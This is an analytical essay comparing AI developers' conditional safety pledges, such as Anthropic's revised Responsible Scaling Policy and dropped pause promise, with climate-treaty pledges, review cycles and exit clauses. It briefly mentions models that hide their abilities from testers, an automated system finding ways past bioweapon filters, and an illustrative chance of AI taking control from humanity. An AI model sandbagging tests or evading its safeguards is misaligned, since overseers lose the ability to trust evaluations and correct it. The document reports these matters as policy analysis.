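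The statements showed that the leaders wanted a slower race, or at least wanted to look as if they did. Unlike A to E, they didn't set thresholds. In the words Berkowitz quotes, none of the four said how many competitors would have to slow down, by how much, or for how long, before their own company would do the same. Without those details, observers can't tell a company that is willing to slow down from one that will always find a reason to wait.

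#### The limit set by China

Amodei's one stated condition was that companies in democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. If they slowed down further, he argued, Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious danger to national security. If the US lead were nine months, for example, American companies could give up six months and still be three ahead, but giving up twelve would put them three behind.

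AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* disputes this arithmetic's assumption that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal algorithms or the models themselves, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. If every two months of American delay also delayed China by one month, a twelve-month slowdown would shrink a nine-month lead to three months instead of reversing it.

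How to measure the lead is also open to dispute. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a few months' lead in research. Computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments, and the US would keep it if training slowed down. The advantage would be much less secure if export controls on chips failed.

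Amodei now seems fairly unconcerned about the limit. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by November Amodei thought the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz agrees with this assessment.

AI Futures Project also suggests that the US government cap the risk companies may take, tighten the cap if China adopts similar rules and relax it if China speeds up. In its illustrative example, racing at full speed might carry a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity, and a well-run cap that kept America ahead might reduce this to about 40%. Much of the danger could therefore remain if staying ahead of China always came first.

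#### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their statements were either a pre-election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies. That same day, he also promoted the argument that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up.

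Sacks was in effect asking one of the companies to act as Developer E and go first. That is too harsh a test of sincerity, because a company can refuse to go first and still mean what it says. Developers A to D, for example, all truly want to pause with others, but none of them will pause alone.

But Sacks had a point that a company can easily say it would slow down under the right conditions. The public needs to know those conditions, or see the company take a first step that requires some sacrifice, before giving it any credit. Letting in evaluators was a step of that kind, though a small one compared with delaying a model.

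Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the matter to the companies. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal. A slowdown agreed among the leaders might preserve their lead, which gives them a reason other than safety to favour it. That interest could also make them more likely to keep the agreement, but it is a poor reason to let them write its terms.

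### Does pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's case for dropping its promise rests on the claim that a lone pause could do more harm than good. Anthropic states it in a few lines, but the argument needs five premises:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, not just one.
2. If one developer pauses, the others will carry on.
3. The others have weaker protections than the one that pauses.
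4. The developer that pauses will lose its ability to do useful safety research and to influence the field.
5. These losses outweigh the danger that its own models would have added.

Hardly anyone disputes that the danger depends on what every developer does, but one company's contribution need not be small. A leading developer adds to the danger through its own models and by speeding up its rivals. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "accelerates the field". A pause by the leader could therefore slow some of the companies behind it, even if none of them chose to stop.

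Whether rivals would carry on if one company paused depends partly on what the companies expect of each other. In a stag hunt, a company that assumes its rivals will race helps cause the race. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. But a company that stops without clear proof of danger may just look alarmist and lose customers and investors to a competitor. This objection is stronger because Anthropic had trouble showing that its models had crossed a threshold. It is somewhat weaker because the leaders of Anthropic's main competitors said publicly in September that they want to go slower.

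The claim about weaker protections is true of some rivals but doubtful for others. The Future of Life Institute graded OpenAI and Google DeepMind just below Anthropic but failed xAI. A pause by Anthropic might reduce care at the frontier only modestly if it mainly helped OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but would reduce it more if it mainly helped xAI. A careful company also becomes less careful if it keeps pace with careless rivals by accepting the same risks.

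Anthropic's claim about safety research is probably the weakest part of the case. Carlsmith notes that a developer can leave the race and keep doing safety research, perhaps with a larger share of its resources. In his September essay, Amodei himself calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well, and argues that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger. A company that stopped building stronger models could spend that time studying the ones it has.

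There are reasonable objections to pausing. A company that paused couldn't study problems that may appear only in stronger models, and without new products it would eventually run short of money for research. It would also lose influence. Amodei argues that good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them, and that leading companies are best placed to spread them, though he accepts that companies further behind can do so to some extent. These objections count more against a long pause than against one lasting a few months.

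The last premise compares the risk if Anthropic pauses with the risk if it continues, and nobody has measured either. Suppose rivals would create a 10% chance of disaster if Anthropic paused. If Anthropic continues, its own models add 2 percentage points, but its research and example reduce the risk from rivals to 7%. The total is then 9%, so continuing is safer. If its research and example reduce the risk from rivals only to 9%, the total is 11% and pausing is safer. Reasonable people could believe either set of numbers.

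Every developer can also make this argument, believing that it is more careful than the rest and that its own pause would leave the field to worse companies. If all five developers in the earlier example reasoned this way, none would pause first. Some people would reject the comparison altogether. Carlsmith mentions the view that a company shouldn't risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will do so anyway.

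Even if all five premises are true, they justify only part of what Anthropic did. They are a reason not to promise a long pause regardless of what others do, but they don't rule out promising a short pause while it has a lead, or a pause that others have agreed to join. Version 3.0 keeps a promise to pause while Anthropic has a lead. Anthropic could have gone further on joint pauses by saying publicly which competitors would have to pause for it to do the same. It could also press harder for rules that bind everyone, which Williams and Freund said in March 2026 followed from its own reasoning. Amodei's November essay, which outlines a federal law that would include limits on the pace of development, suggests that he has come to agree, though he still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

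### Who decides that a condition has been met

Kyoto's starting condition needed no judgment. The treaty would take effect 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialized countries to cover 55% of that group's 1990 emissions, which the UN added up from a fixed list. Russia could delay the treaty by not ratifying, but it couldn't dispute whether the condition had been met. The EU and Australia judged for themselves whether other countries had done enough to trigger their higher targets, and both stayed at their lower ones.

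Like the EU's and Australia's conditional climate pledges, the AI clauses let whoever made the promise judge whether its conditions are met. Anthropic decides whether one of its three situations applies, and warns that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its best judgment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders make the final decision. In both cases, the people who decide work for a company that would gain from finding that its rivals are careless, or that the evidence of their care is too weak.

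Anthropic now requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as its chief executive, to approve the Risk Report when it goes ahead with a model largely because competitors pose much the same danger anyway. The trust helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let it request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer. The trust's members have less reason to exaggerate how careless competitors are because they have no financial stake in Anthropic, though they still depend on the company for most of what they know about those competitors.

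Evidence about rivals is harder to get than evidence about one's own models. A developer can test a competitor's released products, but it can't see the models the competitor uses internally, the security around them or the training that produced them. It may learn that a rival has built something dangerous only when the rival releases it. So a company that sincerely tries to keep a conditional promise could still misjudge whether the condition has been met.

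Outside evaluators with access to several companies, as METR had in its trial assessment, could confirm that a competitor had paused or adopted a certain safeguard without revealing how its models work. Anthropic and its rivals would first have to agree on what counts as a pause and let the evaluator tell the others when one of them broke it.

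## Review cycles and the rewriting of pledges

"Review" can mean checking performance against a fixed promise or changing the promise. Kyoto's expert teams only checked performance, since each country's target stayed the same for five years. Under the Paris Agreement, a country changes its promise when it submits a new NDC. AI developers often check and change their promises at the same time, so a company that finds it has broken a promise can change the promise instead of its behaviour. An outside evaluator could then confirm that the company has kept the rewritten promise.

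### How a cycle can raise or lower a promise

Regular revision could make pledges gradually more ambitious. A government that doesn't know what clean power will cost might promise to cut emissions by 20%, find it cheaper than expected, and promise 35% next time. It can also see whether other countries kept their small promises before it risks a bigger one. That should suit the many people who cooperate only if others do.

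But a party can also revise a pledge to avoid breaking it. Suppose a country promised to cut its emissions from 100 to 70 by 2030 and is on course for 80. If in 2028 it changes the target to 80, it can report success in 2030 without making any extra cuts.

### The Paris cycle

Governments complete a global stocktake of the world's progress towards the agreement's goals about a year before each five-yearly round of NDCs. The first ended in December 2023 with a call to triple renewable energy capacity and move away from fossil fuels, and countries were supposed to use it in setting their 2035 targets. The next is due in 2028. A stocktake can show that the total effort is too small, but it doesn't identify which countries should do more.

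Under the Paris Agreement, each new national target "will" go beyond the last. This is usually read as a strong expectation rather than a legal duty, because the agreement uses "shall" for legal duties. Countries may adjust a target between rounds to make it more ambitious, but there is no penalty for weakening one. In 2020, Brazil repeated its promise to cut emissions by 43% from their 2005 level. But it had raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions, so the same percentage allowed roughly 400 million tonnes more in 2030. Brazil restored the original limit in 2023, after a change of government.

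Most countries missed the deadline for the latest round, which was 10 February 2025. Carbon Brief counted only 13 that had filed by then.

| Date | Members with a new NDC |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 |
| 9 November 2026 | 163 |

The September figure comes from IISD's *Ahead of COP 30, UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs*, which also reports that those countries produced only about 30% of global emissions. The UN therefore had to write its main assessment of the new pledges before most had been filed. The December figure is from the UN's development agency, UNDP, and the latest is from UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a negotiating document from the November 2026 climate conference. About thirty members had still not filed by then, 21 months after the deadline.

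Countries seem to have cared more about the annual climate conference than about the deadline. According to UNDP, 53 filed pledges in November 2025, as political momentum built before and during that year's conference. But more than 50 others that had been expected to file at the conference delayed until 2026.

The new targets are stronger than the old ones mainly in that they cover a later year. The International Energy Agency concludes in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* that the yearly pace of cuts is no faster than under the 2030 targets. A country can follow the rule about going beyond its last target and still cut emissions more slowly. If it promised to reduce emissions from 100 units in 2020 to 70 in 2030, it has to cut 3 units a year. A 2035 target of 60 is lower, but requires cutting only 2 a year after 2030.

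Other assessments are more favourable. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) found that the combined emissions of the countries that had filed by then would peak before 2030 and then fall strongly. *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, compared new pledges with several ways of sharing out the necessary cuts among countries. Almost all the pledges were consistent with at least one way of sharing the cuts needed to stay below 2°C, but only five were consistent with any way of sharing those needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. One full cycle has therefore produced further pledges, but not a clear acceleration.

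### An experiment on pledge and review

Nobody can observe what governments would have promised without the Paris review process. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, simulated the negotiations in a laboratory, with a review for some groups but not others.

In the experiment, 195 students in Germany played in 39 groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep any chip or give it to the group. Each chip given paid €0.05 to every member. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the chance of this loss by 2 percentage points, so a group that gave all 100 was safe. Players also had a separate fund, €19 in most groups, so that nobody could end up owing money.

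The black chips stand for cheap emissions cuts and the red chips for expensive ones. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not avoid the loss without giving red ones. Once a group had given 50 chips, giving another red chip cost its owner €1 and earned each member €0.45, of which €0.05 was a direct return and €0.40 came from the lower chance of losing €20. This left the owner €0.55 worse off but the group of five €1.25 better off overall. Including the €19 fund, each player got €24 if everybody gave all their chips and €14.50 if everybody kept them.

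Each player first proposed a target for the group, and the middle proposal became the target. Players then pledged individual amounts before giving their chips in two stages. Targets and pledges weren't binding, but everyone could see them and what each player gave.

One set of groups had no review. In the other three sets, players graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw each player's average grade. The grades didn't affect anyone's pay. The three sets differed only in when the grading took place.

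| When players graded each other | Proposed target, compared with no review | Pledges | Chips given |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the pledges | 13 chips higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Between the two giving stages | 6 chips higher, possibly by chance | Higher | No clear difference |
| At the end | 13 chips higher | Higher | 19% higher, borderline evidence |

Review clearly raised targets in two of the three versions. The evidence that it raised pledges was somewhat weaker, and the evidence that it raised actual giving was weaker still. Grading at the end worked best, but it lowered the average chance of the €20 loss only from 84% to 62%. In every version, groups pledged less than their target and gave less than they had pledged.

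Barrett and Dannenberg found that a high pledge was almost always necessary for a high contribution, but some players pledged a lot and gave little. One or two such players in a group usually led to a bad result, partly because the others noticed and gave less in the second stage.

The experiment had only one round, so it could test whether judgment by others changes behaviour but not whether pledges grow over several cycles. Other pledge-and-review experiments have had better results, possibly because they let people test their partners' willingness to cooperate at little risk. Real reviews are harder than the one in this experiment, partly because countries state their targets in different units.

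### How often AI developers rewrite their frameworks

Anthropic revised its RSP eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. The change log at the end of the policy shows both tightening and loosening. The table leaves out versions 3.1 and 3.3, which mainly adjusted definitions.

| Version | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; fewer exact rules for testing |
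| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | No promise to pause regardless of competitors |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews | Nothing |
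| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Fewer staff are guaranteed the full Risk Report |

Apart from the new thresholds, most of the additions concern reporting and oversight, while several of the deletions concern what Anthropic must do about a dangerous model. The deletions fit the July 2026 finding that leading developers had weakened their safety protocols, but "weakened" is too simple a description of the whole policy because it leaves out the additions.

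Other developers have revised their frameworks less often, but they too have weakened some commitments and strengthened others. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and added its escape clause, but it also began to study new dangers, such as models that hide their abilities from testers. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the first revision, Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The second revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk OpenAI had stopped tracking.

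#### From three months to six

Anthropic's first RSP required a full round of evaluations at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The company explained that the shorter interval had led teams to run tests often instead of making them more thorough. It also said that the three extra days had produced better evaluations.

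This is a sensible reason, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability, but a three-day delay doesn't by itself justify an extra three months. The same review found that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to show the safety margin the policy required. The new policy dropped the exact margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence. Anthropic was candid about both failures and judged that they posed minimal risk, but in each case it responded partly by relaxing the rule it had broken.

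Usefully, the new schedule also required Anthropic to evaluate a model again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, even if six months had not passed. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

#### The timing of Risk Reports

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. It has kept to that schedule so far, publishing the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, after nearly all the allowed time had passed. The next is due by mid-February 2027.

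Since July, a report may describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so a reader could be relying on information about seven months old just before the next report appears. To reduce this problem, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It promises the same within 30 days of judging that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public.

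### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Most of the safety goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap have public deadlines. The company hopes these will make its departments work together on tasks they might otherwise neglect. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to make them easier "because we simply can't execute". It keeps the old versions so anyone can see what has changed. The public list leaves out some details that staff and the board can see.

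Anthropic's archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, gives a result for every goal due by the end of October 2026 and for one goal the company finished early.

| Goal | Original date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done; logged on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April | Done on 29 March |
| Plan a test version of a highly secure research environment | 15 May | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
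| Publish policy proposals | 1 July | Done; logged on 8 July |
| Build a tool to check which model produced an output | 30 September | Done |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Find ways past its own safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |

This is a good record, and at least one of the successes seems substantial. Anthropic compared an automated system with outsiders paid to find ways around its bioweapon filters. The system equalled or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two, while the outsiders had weeks or months. The policy goal was easier to meet, but people outside the company can check whether it was met. In a June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models,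 work with outside evaluators and disclose incidents.

The postponed goal shows how a company can avoid missing a deadline by revising it. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to put the staff on a different security goal. It would probably have missed the original date. But it explained the decision publicly, and the new date still fell within the six months it had originally allowed for its security projects. It later admitted that it had done little on physical security, which was part of the plan.

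The clearest shortfall is the goal about Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic had promised to check a representative sample of its training data against the document and to thoroughly test its arguments that its models were safe. It stopped doing the data checks routinely after they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It tested the arguments, but less extensively than it had intended. Eighteen days after the deadline, it retired the goal and said it would consider which alignment goals were most effective. That left the Roadmap with no dated alignment goal.

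Anthropic grades itself on all this. In the laboratory experiment, players graded themselves about one point better than the other players graded them. Anthropic's grades may be fairer, since it published its shortfalls, but outsiders can't check most of them. thezvi makes the more basic objection that almost none of the commitments in the new policy would meaningfully restrict which models Anthropic releases, even if it kept them all.

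Some goals are also hard to fail because explaining a decision not to act is enough to meet them. Anthropic has promised to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to make one. In May, it met a similar promise about data retention by announcing that it would set no further goal. Its more demanding goals are not yet due. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of sabotage or theft.

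### Faster cycles or a rule against late weakening?

A five-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI, and the leading frameworks already change quickly. Frequent revision lets a developer replace a test that its models have outgrown or cover a danger that nobody had foreseen. But each revision is also a chance to weaken a promise, and the temptation is greatest when keeping the promise is about to require a sacrifice.

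Anthropic loosened its safety policy twice in the two months before 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. On 31 March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it developed ASL-3 models. On 14 May, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the dropped ASL-4 promise at the time of the release. The article was later updated to note that a marked-up copy of the policy recorded the change, although the company's version history page didn't highlight it.

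Anthropic defended the security change by saying that the main weapons danger came from many people getting unguarded access to a model. It said this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by one of a few skilled employees. This may well be right, but the change came eight days before the rule first applied, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was a genuine correction or a convenient one.

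A notice period would make the difference less important. Suppose a safeguard would delay a model by four months, but a weaker rule can't take effect for six. The developer then can't avoid the delay by rewriting the rule. If it thinks the rule is mistaken, it can still change it for later models. Stricter rules could take effect at once. Under its current policy, Anthropic can change the RSP only with its board's approval and after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

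The notice period should apply to every weakening of a pledge, not only to those made when a trigger is near. Otherwise the developer would have to declare that a trigger was near, which it would have a reason to avoid. The rule would still need an exception for promises that turn out to be harmful or impossible to keep, perhaps with an outside reviewer's approval. A developer may also promise less if it can't quickly undo a promise. Because the developer could try to repeal the notice rule itself, the rule would have to cover its own repeal.

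For a promise to hold back a model, a notice period for weaker rules would probably help more than faster reviews, because the promise matters only if it is still in force when its trigger is met. Tests and technical safeguards, however, need frequent updates, ideally whenever a model becomes much more capable, as with the fourfold rule and the separate analyses that Anthropic promises between Risk Reports. No leading developer seems to have tried such a notice period, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives and a few episodes like that of May 2025.

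## Exit clauses and the cost of leaving

Countries must give a year's notice before leaving the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement. Canada left Kyoto and the United States left Paris with few visible consequences, although the rules affected when they could leave. An AI developer can usually drop a safety pledge on the day it announces the change.

### Why treaties let members leave

A government negotiating a treaty doesn't know how burdensome it will be in ten years. An exit clause limits the damage if the treaty turns out badly. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) argues that more governments therefore join treaties with such clauses, and may promise more in them. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) gives the example of the European Union's incoming members, who campaigned for an exit clause before the eastward expansion of 2004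 as a safeguard against future policies they might dislike.

The drawback of an exit clause is that it makes each promise worth less. Some members will leave as soon as compliance becomes expensive, and the others, expecting this, will invest less in complying. A government is unlikely to rebuild its power grid for a pact that its main trading rival could quit next month.

Here is how the trade-off might look for a climate treaty, with invented numbers:

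| Exit rule | Countries that join | Cut each one promises (million tonnes) | Share of promises kept | Total cut (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 5 | 10 | 90% | 45 |
| One year's notice | 8 | 15 | 70% | 84 |
| Exit at any time | 10 | 20 | 20% | 40 |

With these numbers, the one-year rule does best. But if countries kept 60% of their promises even when they could leave at any time, the loosest rule would deliver 120 million tonnes, more than either of the other two.

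Banning exit doesn't reliably keep members in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the same way. They all returned within a few years. Helfer also warns that if leaving is too hard and costs rise unexpectedly, members may stay in and break the rules.

States rarely leave treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state left a treaty while others remained bound, compared with 74,255 ratifications. Exits are rare partly because many treaties require little, so a low exit rate, like a high compliance rate, is weak evidence that a demanding promise would last.

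### The notice rules

Kyoto and Paris have the same exit rule. A country can give notice after three years as a member, and it leaves one year after the UN receives the notice. It doesn't have to give a reason.

Other treaties have looser or much stricter exit terms. Huikuri (2023) notes that a country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, while the Energy Charter Treaty keeps protecting existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Most treaties don't require a country to give reasons for leaving. Arms control treaties often do, but they usually let the departing country judge whether its reasons are good enough.

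Under the general rules of treaty law, according to Helfer's *Exiting Custom* (2010), a country normally can't leave only part of a treaty, and it remains responsible for any violations it committed before its exit took effect.

### Canada leaves Kyoto

Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002 and promised to keep its average emissions 6% below their 1990 level. In 2009 its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level, roughly a quarter more than the target allowed. The Conservative government that took office in 2006 made clear early on that it didn't expect to meet the target.

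Peter Kent, the environment minister, announced the withdrawal on 12 December 2011, and the UN received formal notice three days later. Canada's membership ended on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the five-year period its target covered. If Canada had waited until January 2012 to give notice, it would still have been a member when the period ended.

Canada could not be held responsible for violating its target because it left before any violation had occurred. Countries had until November 2015 to buy any units they lacked, so in 2012 even a country far above its allowance could still comply.

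Kent said that complying would have meant spending 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign credits, or about $1,600 per family, but the real cost would probably have been far lower. At its 2009 rate of emissions, Canada would have been short by around 700 million tonnes over the five years, so his figure works out to about $20 a tonne. Credits from projects in developing countries cost only about €4 a tonne when Canada gave notice, and less than €1 by the end of 2012. An order that large might have raised the price, though Russia and Ukraine had billions of surplus units to sell.

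By leaving the Kyoto Protocol, Canada avoided an official finding that it had broken its promise. It avoided little else, because the protocol's penalty would have tightened a second target that Canada had already refused to accept.

Kent also complained that Kyoto didn't cover the United States or China. That was already true when Canada ratified the treaty, more than a year after President Bush rejected it. Helfer distinguishes between leaving because circumstances have changed unexpectedly, which other countries tend to forgive, and leaving to escape a bargain whose terms were clear from the start. Canada's exit looks more like the second kind, though the government that withdrew could fairly say that its predecessor had made the bargain.

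China called Canada's decision to leave the Kyoto Protocol regrettable, and a negotiator for Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, called it an act of sabotage. But Canada stayed in the UN climate convention and joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 on the same terms as everyone else.

### The United States leaves Paris twice

| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
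| Formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit took effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Return | 19 February 2021 | None so far |

The first exit took almost three and a half years because the agreement had been in force for less than a year when President Trump announced the withdrawal. He had to wait until November 2019 to give notice, and the exit took effect the day after the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden, who won that election, applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was out for only 107 days.

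The second exit took about a year because the three-year wait had already run out. If the agreement had required four years' notice, the United States would be due to leave on 27 January 2029, a week after the next president takes office, and that president could cancel the notice. An exit rule seems to help most when the delay it imposes lasts longer than the political pressure to leave.

A notice period delays a country's legal exit from a treaty but doesn't keep its policies in place. In 2017 Trump said that the United States would immediately stop carrying out the Paris Agreement, more than three years before it could legally leave. His 2025 order also treated withdrawal as immediate, despite the treaty's notice period.

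On 7 January 2026, Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 climate convention. The convention too requires a year's notice, so the country remains a member until at least January 2027. This exit may be harder to reverse than the other two. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

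### Did other countries then do less?

No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement after its first exit, and several made stronger pledges around that time. China pledged in September 2020 to become carbon neutral before 2060. That December, the EU raised its 2030 target from a 40% emissions cut to at least 55%. Brazil weakened its target that month, but most large emitters did not.

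Funding followed a similar pattern. Governments initially pledged about $10.3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. The United States pledged $3 billion of this but delivered only $1 billion. It pledged nothing in the next round, in 2019, while the other donors raised their total from about $7.3 billion to almost $10 billion.

These cases are evidence against a general collapse, but not against a smaller effect, because the EU and China might have promised even more if the United States had stayed. The latest targets don't show whether the US exit had such an effect either. Countries filed them late, as they had in the previous round. The pace of cuts hardly improved, but an energy crisis and the war in Ukraine, which came between the two rounds, could also explain that.

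It is just as hard to tell whether Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol influenced other countries. Japan and Russia refused to take on second Kyoto targets, but both had announced this before Canada gave notice.

The evidence is better on how leaving a treaty affects the country that leaves. Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty, and measured how often other countries later joined treaties that the leaver already belonged to. Over the next seven years, countries that had shared the abandoned treaty with the leaver joined 7.9% less often than comparable countries that had not. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means about 339 ratifications instead of 368.

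Countries outside the treaty didn't change their behaviour, although they knew about the exit too. Schmidt concludes that leaving damages a state's relations with the partners it has let down more than its reputation with the world at large. The damage was greater when the exit attracted more attention. After exits from environmental and human rights treaties, the damage was mostly limited to those two fields. Schmidt found little sign that relations with the partners were already declining before the exits.

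A 7.9% drop is modest, and a government facing a bill of several billion dollars might well accept it. The study also measures only how many treaties countries joined, not how hard they tried to keep them.

### How a developer leaves a pledge

The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text has no procedure for leaving earlier and doesn't specify which country's regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the commitments were not linked to the order and remained in place after it was revoked.

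When a pledge has no exit procedure, outsiders can struggle to tell whether a company has left it. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would make this clearer. A country remains a member of a treaty unless it sends formal notice, so removing a web page would not create the same confusion.

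Safety frameworks have rules for changing them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can't veto the change. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes. Anthropic kept these rules in version 3.4 of the policy.

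OpenAI's rules are a little looser. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. A board committee oversees the process and can reverse the leaders' decisions, but the full board doesn't have to approve each change.

| Commitment | When a party can leave or change it | Notice | Reasons required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto and Paris | After three years | One year | No |
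| White House commitments, 2023 | No rule | None | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | At any time | None | Yes |
| Anthropic's RSP | When the board approves | None | No, only a list of changes |
| OpenAI's framework | When its leaders approve | None | No |

Developers can also drop one part of a commitment and keep the rest, which treaty law normally does not allow countries to do. Canada had to withdraw from Kyoto entirely to escape its target, whereas Anthropic deleted its promise to pause and still has a Responsible Scaling Policy. Dropping one promise is better for safety than abandoning the whole document, but this option makes the promise easier to abandon, because the company can still present itself as having a safety policy.

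### The reaction to Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety pledge is the best test so far of the consequences a developer faces for leaving a pledge. Anthropic argued that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe. Many of its critics agreed that it should no longer be bound to pause, but objected to how it had originally described the promise.

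#### The charge of broken trust

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. thezvi quotes an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

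Critics say that people relied on such assurances when deciding whether to work at Anthropic or support it. If so, Anthropic got much of the benefit of the promise before it had to keep it. Helfer describes the same problem in treaties, where a country can receive what its partners owe it and then leave before its own obligations come due. Leaving openly then does little to protect the country's reputation.

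Ruben Bloom, another critic, points to an earlier case. He recalls hearing from employees in 2022 that Anthropic had committed not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. The company later did push it forward, and by then people were citing the RSP as the reason to trust it. Whether Anthropic ever officially made the earlier promise is disputed. But Helfer expects repeated exits to hurt a reputation about as much as repeated violations, and several critics' reactions fit that expectation.

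#### The reply that the promise was always conditional

Anthropic has a fair defence in the text of its old policy, which allowed the company to revise it. A footnote also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent ones. Hubinger maintains that he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Before the change, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had reportedly described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment.

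But the footnote applied only if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds or was about to. As thezvi points out, the new policy allows Anthropic to pass a threshold before any other developer does. So the footnote shows that the promise had an exception, but not that it was as weak as what replaced it. Williams and Freund add that many people seem to have read the promise as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

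#### The case for admitting it

Even some of the harshest critics think it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to keep one that nobody would honour. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. thezvi thanks the company for announcing the change in advance, and considers this more honest than silently breaking the promise later or rewriting it just before a release. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view.

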